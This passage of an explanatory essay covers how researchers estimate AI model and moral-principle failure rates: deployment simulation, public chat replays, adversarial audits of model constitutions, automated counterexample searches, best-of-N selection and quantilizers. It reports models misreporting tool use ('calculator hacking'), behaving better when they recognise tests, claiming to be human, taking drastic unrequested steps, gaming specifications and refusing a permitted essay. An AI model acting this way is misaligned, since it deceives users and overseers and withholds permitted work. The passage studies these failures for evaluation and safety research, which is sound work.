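
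### Replaying real conversations

AI companies can draw samples far larger than any survey of promises. The most developed method of this kind is *deployment simulation*, which OpenAI described in June 2026. Before anyone outside the company has used a new model, the method estimates how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often a new model will misbehave in use. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove information that identifies the users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools or producing hateful content. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies that show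 it. Once the new model is in use, the researchers grade its real replies in the same way and compare the results.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

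Forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues improved the simulation after the release but finalized their forecasts before they looked at the real rates. The worst of these forecasts was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

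Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. To separate the effect of these differences from changes in what users ask, they had GPT-5.4 answer both older conversations and ones from its own period of use. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask next year. But these models were only a few months apart, and a product that let people do entirely new things could change their questions much more.

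A method that needs far fewer resources did about as well overall as deployment simulation. It assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common in the new model as in the last one. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation beat this method in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but nobody can tell before the release which categories will have them.

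The sample size limits how rare a behaviour the method can measure. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 would contain one case on average and none 37% of the time. New kinds of misbehaviour are harder to detect, because someone has to notice that the cases belong together. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, so they could rule out only those more common than about 2.9 in 100,000. The rule of three, which assumes that one appearance is enough for detection, would have given a limit of 0.4 in 100,000.

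### A comparison with difficult prompts

OpenAI also tests its models on Challenging Prompts, which it chose from real conversations because earlier models had misbehaved in them. They are therefore the product of a deliberate search. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers involving violence on 16.9% of the challenging prompts for that category, more than 1,200 times its rate in ordinary use, which was 13.7 in every 100,000 replies.

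OpenAI would not treat the 16.9% result on difficult prompts as a forecast for ordinary use, but results on such prompts might still rise and fall with the real rate. Williams and colleagues tested this on 13 occasions when the real rate of some kind of unsafe content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 7 times, about as often as chance would, while deployment simulation did so 12 times.

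Failure rates on difficult prompts do not always move in the same direction as rates in ordinary use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the difficult prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in ordinary use. A fixed set of difficult prompts can also miss a failure that ordinary users run into. No model gave an unsafe answer on the extremism prompts, but all of them did in ordinary use, where GPT-5.4's rate was more than five times the previous model's.

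Williams and colleagues also compared the sizes of the forecasts. They used three earlier models to estimate how results on difficult prompts related to real rates, then applied that relationship to GPT-5.4. Deployment simulation came closer to the real rate in 6 of 9 categories. This evidence is weaker, because three models are very few for estimating such a relationship and the researchers corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results. For violence, the difficult prompts gave a slightly better forecast, 12.1 per 100,000 against the simulation's 11.5.

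OpenAI still uses difficult prompts and deliberate attacks, and describes simulation as a complement to them. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear even in a well-drawn sample of one million.

### A version for outsiders

Few people outside OpenAI can sample ChatGPT conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

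Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models. For the three newest models, the forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rate on average, although the conversations were two or three years old. 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about eleven in either direction. Forecasts from WildChat were worst for misbehaviour connected with using tools or carrying out long tasks. That isn't surprising, as about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% were only a greeting.

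This suggests that an old, unrepresentative sample of ordinary use can still give a rough idea of how common a failure is, as long as the failure occurs in the kinds of conversation the sample contains.

### From a model's behaviour to a principle's verdicts

Deployment simulation measures how often models misbehave by the standards in OpenAI's grading instructions. Like Guo and Wolfe's compliance scores, its results don't show whether those standards are right.

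To test a principle, researchers could keep the random sample of conversations but would have to change how they use it. Suppose a user writes that she has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, that her mother has just gone into hospital, and that she doesn't know what to do. The researchers would first turn this into a case, or leave it out if too many facts were missing. They would then record the verdict of "keep your promises" instead of a new model's reply. Here the verdict is that she should help with the move. They would also replace the grader, which checks replies against a written standard, with a judge who had never seen the principle. The judge would decide what the woman ought to do, and the researchers would count a failure if the judge thought she should go to the hospital.

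Checking the result would also be harder. OpenAI tests its forecasts by grading real replies after the release, but it uses the same grader for the forecast and the test. If the grader wrongly treats frank medical advice as unsafe, the forecast and the measured rate will both be too high, and they may still agree perfectly. A similar check on a principle would show whether it disagreed with the judge as often in next year's conversations as in this year's, but not whether the judge was right.

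Simulated conversations can be harder for a model to identify as tests than conventional tests are, but this advantage matters less when testing principles. In work by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but correctly identified nearly all of the conventional tests. A model may behave better than usual when it identifies a situation as a test. The verdict of a written principle is the same whether or not the case is a test, so the concern applies only if an AI model interprets the principle or acts as the judge.

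The number of usable cases would also shrink quickly. If 1% of Anthropic's 37,657 guidance conversations involved a promise (an invented figure), there would be about 377 promise cases. Even if the principle failed in none of them, the upper limit on p would be 0.8%. Getting 30,000 such cases would take an initial sample of about 80 million conversations. The cases would still come from people unsure enough to ask for advice, so the result would probably overstate how often the principle fails in promise decisions generally.

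Finding enough serious decisions to study would be less of an obstacle. In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations each. One of them, the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford University, found that in over half of the conversations it studied, people were handing over consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

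To protect users' privacy, however, the outside groups never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the groups received only categories and percentages. Anthropic found that Claude could put conversations in misleading categories when a question was badly worded, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the originals. Researchers who tested "keep your promises" this way might learn that it had failed in 0.2% of cases, but they couldn't read any of those cases.

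## Searching for failures, and what a search result measures

At the invented rate of one failure in 10,000, a random sample of 30,000 promise decisions would contain about three failures. That is too few to learn how bad the failures can get or how to repair the principle, and finding them would mean reading all 30,000 cases. People who want to learn these things therefore search where failures are likely. This kind of search can find hundreds of failures in an afternoon, but it can't show how common failures are in ordinary life.

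### One round of a search

A search needs a principle, a judge, and a person or program to propose cases. One round goes like this:

1. Propose a case.
2. Work out the principle's verdict on it.
3. Get the judge's verdict, without showing the judge the principle.
4. Score how far the two verdicts disagree.
5. Revise the case in a way that might raise the score, and start again.

Suppose the principle is "keep your promises". The judge rates how wrong it would be to keep the promise, from 0 (perfectly fine) to 10 (terrible), and anything above 5 counts as a failure. In the first case, a woman has promised to meet a friend for coffee and it starts to rain. The principle requires her to go, and the judge gives that a 0. The searcher adds a brother who wants a lift to the station, which gets a 2, and then makes him late for a job interview, which gets a 4. In the next version he has chest pains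 and no ambulance is free. The judge gives this a 10, so the searcher has found a failure on the fourth try. (The ratings are invented.)

If the judge could only answer "keep it" or "break it", the first three cases would all get the same answer, and the searcher would have no reason to prefer the interview case to the rain case. A graded score shows which changes are helping. Some searches skip revision and instead generate a large batch of cases, score them all and keep the highest-scoring ones.

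Either kind tends to end up with absurd cases, since a case with a busload of sick brothers scores at least as high as a case with one. Searchers often add a *plausibility filter*, which rejects cases too strange to be useful. How strict it should be depends on what the principle is for. A criterion of rightness has to be right in every possible case, so the filter should reject only cases that contradict themselves or leave out something the judge needs to know. A parent choosing principles for a child can reasonably reject many more cases. A plausibility filter doesn't remove ordinary-looking cases that the judge gets wrong, and these also raise the score.

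### Philosophers, templates and AI models

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) trace the search for counterexamples back at least to Plato's *Republic*. Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what one owes. Socrates asks about a person who lends you a weapon while sane and wants it back after going mad. Thomson uses much the same method in her work on the trolley problem. She tests Foot's principle with a case that puts a passer-by at the switch, then tests the Kantian principle with a case that adds a loop of track.

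Philosophers are good at finding cases where a principle fails because they understand why a case might cause trouble, so they may need only a few attempts. But the same person usually proposes the case, interprets the principle and judges the result, then publishes only the cases that worked. Nobody knows how many stories Thomson discarded before she settled on the surgeon. Her case can still refute a principle, but it doesn't show how often such a search succeeds.

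Templates make the process more systematic. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses a template that varies three things about the harm in a story: whether it is a means to something good or a side effect, whether it is avoidable or bound to happen anyway, and whether the person in the story causes it or fails to prevent it. Each story therefore has eight versions. GPT-4 filled in the details of 50 stories, which made 400 items. In one of them, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, but local people will lose a place they love during the work. In another version, the city will close that place whatever she does.

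A template suits a question like Foot's, whether killing is worse than letting die, because it can produce two items that differ in almost nothing else. When 100 people rated items from ten of the stories, they were less willing to accept a harm that was avoidable or a means to an end. Whether the person caused the harm or failed to prevent it made no clear difference. These ratings are little evidence about surgeons, because Fränken and colleagues kept to mild harms in that experiment, having found earlier that severe ones could hide the effects of the other factors. A template can also reveal only the kinds of failure that its switches allow for. If a principle fails when the victim has consented, and no switch covers consent, another thousand stories may not reveal the failure.

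Drucker and Mahowald gave one copy of an AI model a simple definition, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for a friend, and had it propose a realistic situation that the definition would misclassify. Another copy repaired the definition, and the process repeated. They did this for 20 concepts, including lying, cheating, forgiving and consenting. Automated searches for counterexamples to philosophers' own moral principles are hard to find, and this is probably the closest to one. But it tests definitions, and even a perfect definition of lying would not determine when lying is wrong.

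Claude Opus 4.5 produced 1,200 counterexamples in runs of ten rounds and judged them itself. It accepted 69% of those against the original definitions but 17% to 30% of those in the second half of a run. These figures are probably too high, because on a sample of 60 counterexamples it accepted 60%, while five human raters accepted 32% on average.

In longer runs, three models from different companies took turns at random for 50 rounds. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%, and the definitions grew from 11 words to 95. It seems more likely that the models had become worse at finding flaws than that few flaws remained, because the definitions' accuracy, as Opus rated it, stopped improving after the second round. Many of the added words described special cases, although the models were instructed not to repair a definition merely by listing exceptions.

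### 410,000 conflicts between values

Zhang and colleagues generated a large number of scenarios instead of revising them over many rounds. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, one of three AI models wrote a user's request that set the two values against each other. To make the requests harder, the models also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one value. In one request, a user about to present to a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, Zhang and colleagues had more than 410,000 scenarios.

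Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and used it to score the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores, using whichever of the two values divided the models more. They counted disagreement as high if it was 1.5 or more, the result if six models scored 1 and six scored 4.

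When models disagree strongly, some of them may still be answering well. To look for failures, Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 scenarios at random from each of three groups and checked five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers, and an answer failed if a majority of them found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Scenarios drawn from | At least one of the five models fails | All five fail |
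|---|---|---|
| All generated scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

In the third group, all five models failed in 0.7% of the scenarios with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most.

This increase is informative because the disagreement scores made no use of the Model Spec. If Zhang and colleagues had selected the scenarios that the judges rated lowest, the failure rate would have risen automatically. Selecting by disagreement also reduces the number of scenarios to judge. To collect 100 scenarios in which all five models fail, researchers would have to judge about 9,100 random ones but only about 2,000 from the third group. However, the models must first answer every scenario in the pool so that researchers can measure their disagreement.

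### What it means when every model fails

Zhang and colleagues argue that when all five models break a rule, especially with very different answers, the fault may lie in the rules. A fault in the model is the more obvious explanation when only one fails. If an acceptable answer exists and each model independently misses it 30% of the time, all five will miss it in only about one in 400 scenarios. If two rules conflict so that every possible answer breaks one of them, all five will fail every time.

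One of their examples is a request for information that could be dangerous but could also serve legitimate research. Helping may break a safety rule, and refusing may break the rule to "assume best intentions". In another, a user asks about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer stressed fairness, another stressed the market, and both broke the rule to keep an objective point of view.

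The calculation wrongly assumes that the models fail independently. One company trained all five, so they may have learned the same bad habit. In another scenario, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec tells them to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues see a tension in the Spec between accuracy and openness. They may be right, but the models could equally well have all disobeyed the Spec. Joint failure is better evidence against the rules when the models have tried different answers, but it still isn't conclusive, because an answer that the judges found only ambiguous also counts as a failure. In their summary of the work, Zhang and colleagues add that models may disagree for reasons unrelated to the Spec, such as differences in the text they were first trained on.

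If one principle requires an act and another forbids it in the same case, at least one of them gives the wrong verdict. We can therefore count a failure without asking a judge what the right act is, although we still need a judge to tell us which principle failed. This works only for principles that give a definite verdict. "Diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty" are more like Ross's duties, which often conflict without any of them being false, so the 410,000 scenarios are not 410,000 failures.

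The 1.1% is the rate of joint failure in scenarios written to create conflict, not a natural rate. Zhang and colleagues drew the scenarios at random, but from a pool in which AI models had written every scenario to create a conflict, often with a pushy user added. Pairing values at random also gave a clash between two obscure values the same chance of appearing as one that comes up every day. Suppose, using an invented figure, that one ordinary conversation in 200 contained a conflict of this sort, and that joint failures never happened in the other 199. The natural rate of joint failure would then be about 1 in 18,000. The pool could also understate some problems, because safety measures blocked many attempts to write scenarios about biological and chemical risks, leaving the most dangerous conflicts underrepresented.

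### Rankings and broken rules

*Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) also generates conflicts, but uses them to learn which values a model puts first. Its system, ConflictScope, takes a set of values from the person running it and writes scenarios in which two of them conflict. Another model plays the user in each scenario, and the tested model's answers are used to rank the values. When models answered freely instead of choosing from a list, they gave less priority to protective values such as harmlessness and more to personal ones such as the user's autonomy. Writing the desired order into a model's instructions brought its ranking 14% closer to the target.

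Ranking a model's values doesn't measure how often it fails, because if the model puts autonomy above harmlessness, somebody still has to decide whether it should. But the difference between free answers and multiple choice is a useful warning that two searches can use the same values and get different results just because the questions are asked in a different way.

Other searches look for disobedience. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran a large one in *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026). They divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 separately testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. An AI agent called Petri then tried to lead each model into breaking the rules during a conversation. They also searched for single prompts that would do the same, because Petri misses some simpler failures. They then checked the suspicious conversations against the relevant document.

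The violation rate on Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 (30 of 200 conversations) to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6 (4 of 205). Repeating the Sonnet 4.6 audit could easily give 1% or 4%, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two models. On the Model Spec, the rate fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. Jakkli and colleagues could not determine whether the newer models had learned the document better, benefited from better training in general, or become better at noticing tests.

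These rates measure disobedience, which can be hard to tell apart from a flaw in the rules. Many of the remaining violations occurred when a business had told the model to play a human character and a user asked whether it was an AI. Under Anthropic's constitution, models should follow most instructions from businesses, but should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. If the constitution makes clear which instruction takes priority, a model that claims to be human has disobeyed it; otherwise, the constitution is partly at fault.

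Audits that test rules one at a time are likely to miss conflicts between them. Zhang and colleagues identify this as a limitation of *SpecEval*, a 2025 automated audit that writes prompts aimed at particular statements in a company's specification. They found that many violations come from trade-offs between principles.

Rates from different audits can be very hard to compare. GPT-4o broke the Model Spec in 11.7% of the conversations that Jakkli and colleagues designed to make it misbehave, but Guo and Wolfe found that it failed 28% of simple, everyday prompts. The difference is more likely to come from Guo and Wolfe's stricter grading than from the model behaving better when an agent was trying to corrupt it. Their grader scored each answer from 1 to 7 and counted anything below 6 as non-compliant, so a mostly good answer could fail. Jakkli and colleagues checked a conversation for violations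 only if it first looked concerning.

### What a search result can support

A single sound counterexample shows that F has a member, no matter how many other cases the searcher discarded. If Zhang and colleagues had generated four million scenarios instead of 410,000, a contradiction among them would be just as real. But each counterexample has to be checked, and a long list of unchecked ones proves little. In the sample from Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, human raters rejected about two thirds of the counterexamples that Opus proposed.

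The worst failure a search finds also sets a minimum for how bad failures can be. If that failure would lead to a child's death, the worst possible failure is at least that severe and could be worse. In the constitution audit, the most severe violation of the Model Spec fell from 10 out of 10 for GPT-5 to 7 out of 10 for GPT-5.2. The drop is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of improvement because the maximum can depend on a single conversation, and one more attempt might have produced a 10 for GPT-5.2 as well.

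The rate under search depends on the principle, the searcher and the budget. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 promise cases, the principle fails in 40 of them, and the program returns the worst 20. The principle fails in 4% of the proposed cases but in all of the returned ones, so the rate under search is 100%. Both figures are correct, but seeing only one can easily mislead a reader. The budget matters too. In Drucker and Mahowald's runs with Opus, 69% of the counterexamples were valid in the first round and 36% over all ten rounds, though the later ones had to defeat repaired definitions.

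A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. If a program proposes 10,000 cases independently and the principle never fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. But this limit applies only to the kinds of cases the program writes. If it never writes about people who make promises under threat, the result is no evidence about such promises. The calculation doesn't work for a search that revises its cases, because those cases aren't independent, and 10,000 variations on one story may provide little more evidence than one case.

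A search that finds no failures is better evidence that there are none if the method has been shown to find failures, for example by testing it on a principle whose failures are already known. In the experiment with 32 sets of historical regulations, the trained model rediscovered about 61% of the known loopholes. If the same method found no loopholes in a new set of rules, that would be some evidence that there were none, but the method could still have missed some.

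Another way to estimate the total number of failures is to run two searches and compare what they find. Suppose the first finds 40 distinct failures, the second finds 30, and 12 are the same. The second search has found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If it also found about 30% of all the failures, there are about 100 altogether. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all failures are equally easy to find. Two AI models with similar training will probably find the same easy failures, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

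### What a report of a search should state

A report on a search should state the starting cases, the budget, the stopping rule, the judge, the plausibility filter and the number of distinct failures. Without these, readers can't tell whether a high rate comes from a bad principle or an intensive search. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a system for auditing AI models, similarly asks auditors to record the behaviour they are testing, the setting and the tools they use at each stage. Its reported rate is a plain average over the cases the auditors designed, so it depends on the mix of cases they chose.

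The starting cases can determine much of the result. Anthropic wrote 181 starting instructions for *Petri 2.0* (2026), a newer version of the auditing agent. It warns that scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute figures depend on how many of the instructions could bring out the behaviour being tested, and that number is "largely arbitrary". If half the starting cases in a test of promise-keeping involve ambulances, the failure rate will be high whatever else the searcher does.

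The budget should include every case proposed, including the unsuccessful ones. The stopping rule matters because a searcher who stops as soon as the results look impressive will tend to exaggerate the failure rate. Fixing the number of rounds in advance avoids this. Readers also need to know who or what the judge was, what it saw and what threshold it used for a failure. In the scenarios that divided the OpenAI models most, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases when a majority of the three judges had to object, and in 49.4% when one objection was enough.

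A filter can remove the cases a searcher needs. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), AI judges check whether each generated conflict is genuine and whether both sides are comparably defensible. This makes sense for studying which values people prefer. But the same filter would probably remove the drowning child case, because hardly anyone thinks keeping a coffee appointment is comparably defensible. It would leave mostly close calls, which are the least useful cases for refuting a principle.

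Making cases more realistic can also have side effects. In *Petri 2.0*, a classifier asks for a rewrite whenever the auditing agent does something implausible. Together with better starting instructions, this roughly halved the rate at which Claude models recognised that they were in a test. Several models also took fewer drastic, unrequested steps. Anthropic read the conversations and found that some opportunities to misbehave had become so inconspicuous that the models missed them, so a lower rate of misbehaviour after filtering doesn't always mean better behaviour.

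Counting only distinct failures keeps variations of one failure from inflating the total. A program that finds the brother with chest pains can replace him with a sister, an uncle and a neighbour, and report four failures where most people would see one. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by measuring how similar the texts were. They identified 300,000 scenarios in which even the closest pairs drew different behaviour from the models, but estimated that only about half, at least 150,000, differed clearly in topic or in the opinion the user expressed. How similar two cases must be to count as one is a matter of judgment, so the report should also state the rule it used.

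Even a careful report can create bad incentives. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan worries that companies under pressure to show good results will make their specifications vaguer or leave out behaviour that is hard to achieve. A heavily hedged moral principle can similarly survive a search by giving no verdict on some cases, so searchers should also report how many of their proposed cases got no verdict.

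## Why the two rates can differ by orders of magnitude

GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers about violence more than 1,200 times as often on OpenAI's difficult prompts as in ordinary use. For simple searches, we can calculate how large such a gap can get.

### Keeping the worst of N cases

Suppose a researcher draws promise decisions at random from ordinary life, where "keep your promises" fails in 1 case out of 10,000. As in any random sample, N independent draws contain no failure with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that they contain at least one is

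1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The researcher then reports only the case that looks most likely to be a failure. She can't report a failure she didn't draw, so her rate under search is at most this figure.

| Cases drawn (N) | Highest possible rate under search | Multiple of p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 100 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | about 950 |
| 10,000 | 63% | about 6,300 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | about 10,000 |

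The principle is equally reliable in every row, but the rate grows with N, at first almost in proportion. The growth slows in larger batches because some contain two or three failures and the researcher still reports only one.

Engineers use the same procedure to improve language models' answers. The model writes n answers to a question, a scoring program rates them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how this changes the probability of each answer. In its simplest example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability and the scorer prefers the second. The user sees the first answer only if all n attempts produce it, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. With ten attempts, an answer that the model gives half the time reaches the user about once in a thousand questions.

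The rates in the table are upper limits because the researcher may not recognise a failure when she has drawn one. Suppose she can't ask the judge about every case, so she uses a quick checklist that flags 90% of failures but also 1% of harmless cases, and reports one of the flagged cases at random. In a batch of 10,000, the checklist flags about 100 harmless cases and, on average, 0.9 failures. Her rate under search is therefore about 0.9% instead of 63%. Drawing a million cases wouldn't help, because the number of flagged harmless cases would grow as fast as the number of flagged failures.

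If the scorer is imperfect, a large enough batch can even make the result worse, as Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. In one of their tests, on school mathematics problems, drawing more answers improved accuracy at first and then reduced it while the scores kept rising, which is another example of Goodhart's law. Similarly, if some rare kind of harmless case scores highest on the researcher's checklist, a large enough batch will usually contain one, and she will report it instead of a real failure.

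### Searches that learn from earlier attempts

A search that revises its cases can need far fewer than one that draws them at random. For example, a case about a promise might vary in four details: what has gone wrong, who is affected, how urgent it is, and whether anybody else can help. If each detail has ten equally likely settings and the principle fails in just one of the 10,000 combinations, a random search will need 10,000 cases on average to find the failure.

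Now suppose the judge's rating rises slightly with each detail that matches the failing combination. The searcher starts with any case, tries the nine other settings of the first detail, and keeps whichever of the ten gets the highest rating. She does the same for each remaining detail and finds the failure after at most 37 cases.

This works only if each detail affects the rating separately. A brother's chest pains and the lack of a free ambulance, for example, might change the rating only when both are present. A searcher who changes one detail at a time would then see no effect from either, and may give up before she tries them together.

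Testers can also guide a search with what they learn from a system that fails more often than the one they are testing. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, did this with five simulated humanoids that had learned to stand without falling over. The median rate was one fall in 110,000 attempts in random trials, compared with one in 33 when they used the search.

Uesato and colleagues used records from earlier in the humanoids' training, when they fell much more often, to train a program that predicted which starting positions were dangerous. Before each trial, they drew 10,000 starting positions at random and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk. Finding a fall by random testing would have taken 77 hours on average. The search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the program.

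They also varied the number of positions they drew before each trial, so we can compare their results with the limit 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The figures are approximate because they are based on medians.

| Starting positions drawn before each trial | Highest possible share of trials with a fall | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 8.7% | 3.0% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 9.1% |

The search came close to the limit with 1,000 positions but fell well short with 100,000. The predictor was evidently good at identifying roughly the most dangerous thousandth of positions, but less good at ranking those within it.

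### A limit on the gap

There is a more general limit, which also covers searches that don't simply draw a batch and keep one case. Let M be the largest factor by which a search raises the probability of any case. In the notation used earlier, S(x) is at most M × D(x) for every case x. Adding this up over all the failures gives

S(F) ≤ M × D(F) = M × p

If the principle fails in 1 of every 10,000 promise cases in ordinary life, and no case is more than 50 times as likely to come up in the search as in ordinary life, then the principle fails in at most 50 of every 10,000 cases the search returns.

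For a search that draws N cases and keeps one, M is N. The search can return a particular case x only if at least one of the N draws produces it. Each draw does so with probability D(x), so the search returns x with probability at most N × D(x).

Someone who wants to keep M small can choose less greedily. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* for AI systems whose goals leave out something their designers care about. It starts from a base distribution of options, such as the things a person might do in the same situation, and ranks them by score. It then picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best. Options in that fraction become 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest are never chosen. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that no option's probability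 can rise by more than this factor, so M is 1/q.

The delivery company could use this method in the software that sets the times its drivers promise to customers. Suppose that when human dispatchers set the times, keeping the promise would be wrong in 1 of every 10,000 deliveries. If the software picks at random from the top 10% of the times a dispatcher might choose, the rate is at most 10 in 10,000, and with the top 1% it is at most 100 in 10,000. If the software compares 10,000 of the dispatchers' options and always takes the best, the rate could be as high as 63%.

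The same limit applies to severity. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's result that picking from the top 10% has an expected harm at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times. The average harm from the dispatchers' times already includes rare failures that kill somebody, and the software can multiply that average by at most M. This holds if we count only harms. If some options also have hidden benefits of unlimited size, the dispatchers' average could be low because great benefits cancel out great harms. Carey shows that in this case only copying the base distribution has a guarantee.

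Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks where a system could get a high score without doing what its designer wanted. Systems built to maximise the score failed in this way. The quantilizers did better than those systems on all three tasks, but on two of them they did somewhat worse than a system that only imitated people.

A search reaches the limit of M × p when all the failures lie among the cases that it made M times as likely. *When to use quantilization* explains that nobody can rule this out in advance, because any strategy that makes some action much more likely does badly if all the hidden losses come from that action.

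Repeated selection can make M much larger. If a search picks from the top tenth of options in each of four rounds, the factors multiply, and M can reach 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000. The searcher with four details needed only 37 cases because each step took a setting that had one chance in ten and made it certain. The number of cases a search examines is therefore a poor guide to M unless the search only selects from random draws. MIRI also warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Even if each choice can raise the rate by only a modest factor, those factors could multiply into a large one over a long series.

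The limit is uninformative when M × p is 1 or more, since no failure rate can exceed 100%. This is the case for the best of 10,000 promise cases, where the more exact calculation gives a rate of 63%.

It is also uninformative when the search can return cases that never arise in the population, as may be true of Thomson's transplant case. Such a case has a natural probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any finite M.

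The rate p must also come from the population that the search selects from. Zhang and colleagues selected their scenarios from a generated pool, so we could use the limit to work out how far their selection might raise the failure rate above the pool's rate, but not how far above the rate in ordinary conversations.

We can also use the inequality the other way round. Dividing by M gives

p ≥ S(F) / M

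Suppose a search that keeps the worst of M = 1,000 random cases returns a real failure in 5% of its runs. Then p, the failure rate in random cases, is at least 0.05 / 1,000, or 1 in 20,000. For the humanoid, a fall in one trial out of 33 with M at 10,000 implies at least 3 falls per million random trials, and the measured rate was about 9. A search with a known M can therefore set a minimum for the failure rate, but it can't show that failures are rare, because a bad search also returns few failures.

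### Clustered and scattered failures

Two principles can have the same natural failure rate and very different failure rates under the same kind of search. Suppose somebody is in danger in 1 of every 1,000 decisions about keeping a promise, and "keep your promises" fails in a tenth of those dangerous cases and in no others. In the rest of the dangerous cases, perhaps somebody else is already helping. The natural failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. But anyone can guess that the principle is more likely to fail when somebody is in danger, and a searcher who asks only for such cases will find that it fails in 10% of them.

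Compare the principle "wish people a happy birthday if you know the date". It goes wrong for a man whose daughter died on his birthday, and for a woman who is hiding her age from her new colleagues. Suppose it also fails once in 10,000 times, but for a different reason each time. The best clue might be that somebody never mentions their birthday, and this might only triple the risk. A searcher who follows the clue will find failures in 3 cases out of 10,000. Her rate is more than 300 times lower than the other searcher's, although p is the same for both principles. (All of these numbers are invented.)

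Scattered failures are hard to guess but not hard to recognise. If a judge reads a full description of every case, including the daughter's death, a search through 10,000 birthday cases has the same 63% chance of finding a failure as a search through 10,000 promise cases. But to find one failure of the promise principle, the judge needs to read only about ten of the cases that involve danger, while finding one failure of the birthday principle takes more than 3,000 cases, even with the clue.

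An example from ARC, an AI alignment research organisation, shows how far the two rates can differ in the other direction. SHA-256 is a procedure that scrambles any text into a string of 256 ones and zeros. Finding a text that produces one particular string is infeasible, but we can easily estimate how often a random text would produce it by treating the output as random. If a rule's failures were as hard to find, we could estimate their natural rate without ever finding one.

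Clustered failures are easier to exploit and easier to fix. The colleague who stole from clients could see at once that a promise of secrecy would protect him, but a short exception for crimes is enough to stop him. No short exception would repair the birthday principle, but a stranger who wanted to use it to hurt somebody wouldn't know whom to choose.

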